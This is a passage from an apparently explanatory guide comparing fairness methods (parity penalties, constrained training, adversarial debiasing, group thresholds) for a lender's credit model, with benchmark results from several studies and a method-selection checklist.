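| 2 | 0.026 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Final value | 0.063 | 0.050 |

If group B made up only 1% of applicants, the right weight would be 0.003. The lender could still ask for a gap of 0.05, but it would have to lower η, because with η at 0.1, λ would overshoot and the gap would keep jumping between 0 and 0.20.

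Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty weights with a constraint enforced by a multiplier, using a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the multiplier did, even with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a stated limit makes people more accountable. Anyone can see that a company has raised its permitted gap from 5 points to 8, but lowering λ looks like routine tuning.

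As shown earlier, a limit can also select a compromise, such as model Y, that no fixed weight reaches. The plain update may still fail to find it, because λ would stay near 0.4 while training alternated between X and Z. On a similar problem with one parameter, Ramirez and colleagues found the right solution only after adding strong damping to the updates.

The update to λ uses the gap's value, not its gradient, so the lender can use the actual decision gap there and keep the surrogate for the parameter step. The update also needs the gap's sign, because batch noise keeps the absolute gap above zero even at parity and could keep λ rising. The lender can use one multiplier for when group A's rate is higher and another for when group B's is, so that errors in the signed gap largely cancel.

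### How constrained algorithms did on neural networks

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* compared four algorithms for constrained training with ordinary training and with a penalty from the fairret library. The network predicted whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, using 17,917 census records. The two groups were white people, 30.8% of whom earned that much, and non-white people, 20.7% of whom did. The network did not receive race as an input.

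The limit applied to the difference between the groups' average prediction losses, and the fairret penalty applied to a difference in accuracy. The benchmark measured demographic parity, but none of the methods optimized for it in training.

- ALM updates a multiplier as above and adds a squared penalty on any violation of the limit.
- SSL-ALM does the same and also keeps the parameters close to their own running average, to steady training.
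- Switching Subgradient checks the limit on each batch. If the limit holds, the step lowers the prediction loss, and otherwise it lowers the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that lowers the loss and roughly respects the limit.

The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. The parity figure is the average distance of the two selection rates from their midpoint, which is half the decision gap.

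| Method | Errors (%) | Parity figure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.9 ± 1.9 | 9.8 ± 0.5 |
| Fairret penalty | 21.1 ± 1.9 | 9.1 ± 1.6 |
| ALM | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 5.8 ± 1.2 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3 ± 1.3 | 8.3 ± 0.6 |
| Switching Subgradient | 21.2 ± 2.0 | 10.3 ± 1.8 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9 ± 2.0 | 8.6 ± 2.4 |

ALM came closest to parity and made the most errors. Since parity was a by-product here, the tuning results are more useful to the lender. Raising the penalty's weight from 2 to 3 increased the validation loss from 0.42 to 0.54. At 4 the loss was 0.68, nearly the 0.69 of a model that gives everyone a probability of one half. The researchers tried no weight between 2 and 3, where a good compromise may lie. Switching Subgradient was as sensitive to its settings as the penalty, with losses from 0.41 to 0.68. The losses for ALM and SSL-ALM stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 at all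 twelve settings tried, although some settings violated the limit by more than others.

A second test used records from Virginia, five groups defined by marital status and a limit of 0.05. The best penalty weight, 0.4, gave a validation loss of 0.512 and almost no violation. SSL-ALM also had almost no violation, but its losses were slightly higher, at 0.530 to 0.542. However, a penalty weight of 0.3 exceeded the limit by 0.03, whereas SSL-ALM met the limit almost exactly at every setting. No existing algorithm has been proven to converge for networks and limits of this kind.

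### Training against a network that guesses the group

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, sees the model's prediction for each applicant and guesses the applicant's group. The adversary trains to guess well. The model trains to predict repayment and to make the adversary guess badly:

model's loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) explains that for demographic parity the adversary sees the prediction without the true label.

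If a crude adversary guesses A for everyone the lender approves and B for everyone the lender refuses, it is right for about 50% of group A and 70% of group B, which add up to 1.20. Guessing without looking at the decisions always gives 1.00, and the excess of 0.20 is the parity gap. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) uses this argument to prove that the best possible adversary's excess over 1.00 is never below the parity gap. The model therefore satisfies parity if even that adversary does no better than blind guessing, but the lender can't conclude anything from the failure of a weak or badly trained one.

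An adversary given raw scores can detect differences that a score-gap penalty misses, as in the earlier four-person example. It can also predict a continuous attribute such as age.

The drawback is instability, because each network's target moves whenever the other one learns. A simplified example replaces the adversary with a single weight w, which starts at zero when the gap is 0.20. At each step, w rises by 0.1 times the gap and the gap falls by 0.1 times w. The gap reaches zero after about 16 steps, but w is then at its peak, so the model keeps moving. After 32 steps the gap is 0.23 in favour of group B, and the swings keep growing. In real training, the prediction loss and smaller steps damp them somewhat. A multiplier can swing in the same way, but it is a single number, so the lender can plot it and slow its updates.

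*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) states that a strong enough adversary with enough data enforces parity if both networks converge, but adds that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) ran adversarial methods five times at each of many settings on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. At a given level of fairness, the best runs of ordinary adversarial training were about as accurate as the best runs of a method that learns only a correction to an existing model. However, the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training varied much more, so a lender that trains once may get a far worse model than the published curve suggests.

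### Setting a threshold for each group

Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged. To approve 44% of both groups, the lender sorts each group by score and approves the top 308 of 700 in group A and the top 132 of 300 in group B. That changes 84 decisions, as Model 1 did in the earlier comparison.

In the earlier example with evenly spread chances of repaying, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.56 for A and falls from 0.50 to 0.40 for B. The lender can also choose the common approval rate openly. For instance, thresholds of 0.50 for A and 0.36 for B approve half of each group.

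*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) describes FairBayes, which can make a partial correction. It uses the pair of thresholds given earlier for λ. Both depend on a single number, which FairBayes finds by repeatedly halving an interval until the gap in approval rates meets the limit. For a permitted gap of 5 percentage points, the lender's thresholds are 0.535 and 0.418, and the approval rates are 46.5% and 41.5%. Changing the limit requires a new search over the saved scores but no retraining.

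The rates match almost exactly, apart from ties, on the applicants the lender used to set the thresholds, but only up to sampling error on new applicants. The lender also needs to know each applicant's group when it decides, and the law may forbid using it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive a version that doesn't require knowing the applicant's group. For two groups and a yes/no decision, it has the same form as the rule given earlier for a signed covariance penalty, so the threshold rises with the applicant's chance of being in group A. If λ in that rule is 0.2, the threshold is 0.54 for someone with a 90% chance of being in group A and 0.44 for someone with a 40% chance. A second model estimates those chances from the applicant's features, and its errors add to the gap that can remain. Like a penalised model,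 this rule can favour people because their irrelevant features resemble group B's.

### The same idea for predicted amounts

An insurer that predicts an amount has no threshold to move, so it works with ranks. Feng and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Fit a separate model for each group.
2. Replace each customer's prediction with its percentile rank within the customer's own group.
3. Learn one rising curve from rank to final prediction, choosing the curve with the lowest loss over all customers.

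Customers with the same rank get the same prediction, so the distributions match. With squared error, the curve is the weighted average described earlier. For losses without such a formula, the third step learns the curve from data. In 100 random splits of the US crime records, this approach gave a lower loss than an older method for fair quantile predictions and kept the difference between the distributions small. For a partial correction, the insurer can use the blend described earlier.

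This method also needs the group at prediction time. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, avoid this requirement by restricting predictions to a grid of values and requiring each value to be about equally common in every group. Their method needs a model that estimates group membership, but the adjustment itself uses only features, not outcomes. A finer grid allows more accurate predictions but adds conditions to satisfy. The final prediction is a random draw from the grid, so two identical customers could get different premiums.

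### What the Unprocessing study tested

The best-known evidence for group thresholds is Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained about 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, each with 49,000 to 2.3 million records. For each dataset, they trained all 20 combinations of four ordinary model types and five fairness methods, using 50 random settings per combination. Two of the fairness methods change the data and three change the training.

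In such comparisons, a fairness method may look good only because it started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model, resetting its group thresholds to maximise accuracy alone. They then took the most accurate unprocessed model and adjusted its group thresholds for each permitted level of unfairness.

That one model matched or beat all the others at every level on every dataset, within the 95% confidence intervals. One of the training methods also took about ten times as long as the ordinary model it was based on. But on three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Training for fairness can evidently produce good scores, even if those scores are then better used with group thresholds.

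Cruz and Hardt measured equalised odds, which compares error rates, so applying their result to demographic parity requires further evidence. In theory, the case for thresholds is at least as strong under parity. When probabilities are accurate and groups are known, the best decisions under parity come from setting a threshold for each group, without the random decisions that exact equalised odds often requires. But real scores can be inaccurate, and the study did not test images or text.

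### Comparisons that test parity directly

Sakata and Fukuchi compared FairBayes with two methods that balance accuracy and parity during training, EPO and FairBiNN. They summarised each trade-off curve in two numbers. The first, coverage, is larger when a method reaches good compromises, and the second is larger when some of its settings give bad ones. The table shows both numbers in that order, averaged over five runs.

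| Data | FairBayes | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.38 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.26 |
| Adult | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.22 |

Neither of the training methods compared with thresholds is an ordinary parity penalty. On coverage, only FairBiNN on UTKFace clearly beats thresholds, and the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Thresholds had the better second number on all four datasets, so they were less likely to give a bad model at an unlucky setting.

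Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, trains the network to gather scores near the fairest thresholds when those scores fall in the range where fairness changes decisions, then applies FairBayes. It beat FairBayes on both measures on every dataset. It also needs the group at prediction time.

Two other comparisons from 2026 favour thresholds. *Fairness vs Performance* tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on a logistic regression for Adult. The best pairs beat a training method that searches for the whole trade-off curve. Fairness was measured by disparate impact, which, like demographic parity, compares selection rates. The study picked the best pairs on the same 40,222 records it used to report their results, which makes thresholds look slightly better than they are. *Where to Intervene?* trained models on artificial records generated to protect privacy. Post-processing stayed reliable on these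 records, while methods that change the data or the training were more fragile. In 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, post-processing also came closer to the ideal combination of fairness and accuracy than changing the data did.

Combining approaches doesn't automatically help. Zhang and colleagues trained networks for fairness until the disparity dropped below a set level, then post-processed them. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used alone.

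These results make adjusted thresholds the baseline for other methods to outperform on tabular data when the lender is allowed to use applicants' group membership. They don't show how thresholds compare with a well-tuned parity penalty, and the evidence for images is mixed.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they require when an applicant arrives and in what happens when the permitted gap changes.

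| Method | Group needed for each new applicant | What it guarantees | Changing the permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity penalty | No | No particular gap | Retrain, usually at several weights |
| Constraint | No | The stated gap on training data, if training converges | Retrain once if the step size still works |
| Adversary | No | Parity, if the adversary is strong enough and both networks converge | Retrain at several weights and seeds |
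| Group thresholds | Yes | The stated gap on the data used to set them | Search saved scores again |
| Thresholds from estimated groups | No, but a second model estimates it | The stated gap, plus that model's errors | Solve for the adjustment again |

The lender can work through the choice in this order:

1. If it may use the group in decisions and knows it for every applicant, it should train the most accurate model it can and set group thresholds on separate data. This is quick, and it gives a trade-off curve that any other method has to beat. A lender that buys its scores and cannot retrain the model has only post-processing to choose from.

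2. If it may not use the group in decisions but has a fixed limit, such as a gap of at most 5 points, constrained training fits best. The lender should feed the actual decision gap into the multiplier's update and set ε somewhat below 5 points, because the gap may grow on new applicants.

3. If parity is one aim among several and nobody has set a limit, a penalty is the reasonable choice. It fits into an existing training program, it is more stable than an adversary, and a sweep over λ shows what each reduction in the gap costs. It is also worth trying on images even where group thresholds are allowed.

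4. An adversary makes sense only when the attribute is continuous or combines several characteristics, and simpler dependence penalties such as distance covariance have failed. The lender should then budget for many runs.

5. A final threshold adjustment is worth adding when a trained model still has a gap on held-out applicants, retraining is expensive and the lender may use the group. If a penalised model approves 322 people in group A and 118 in group B, the gap is 6.7 points. Moving both groups to 44% then changes 28 decisions, compared with 84 for the original model. If the lender may not use the group, it can still move the one threshold that everybody shares, since the gap usually differs from one threshold to another. That also changes how many loans it makes.
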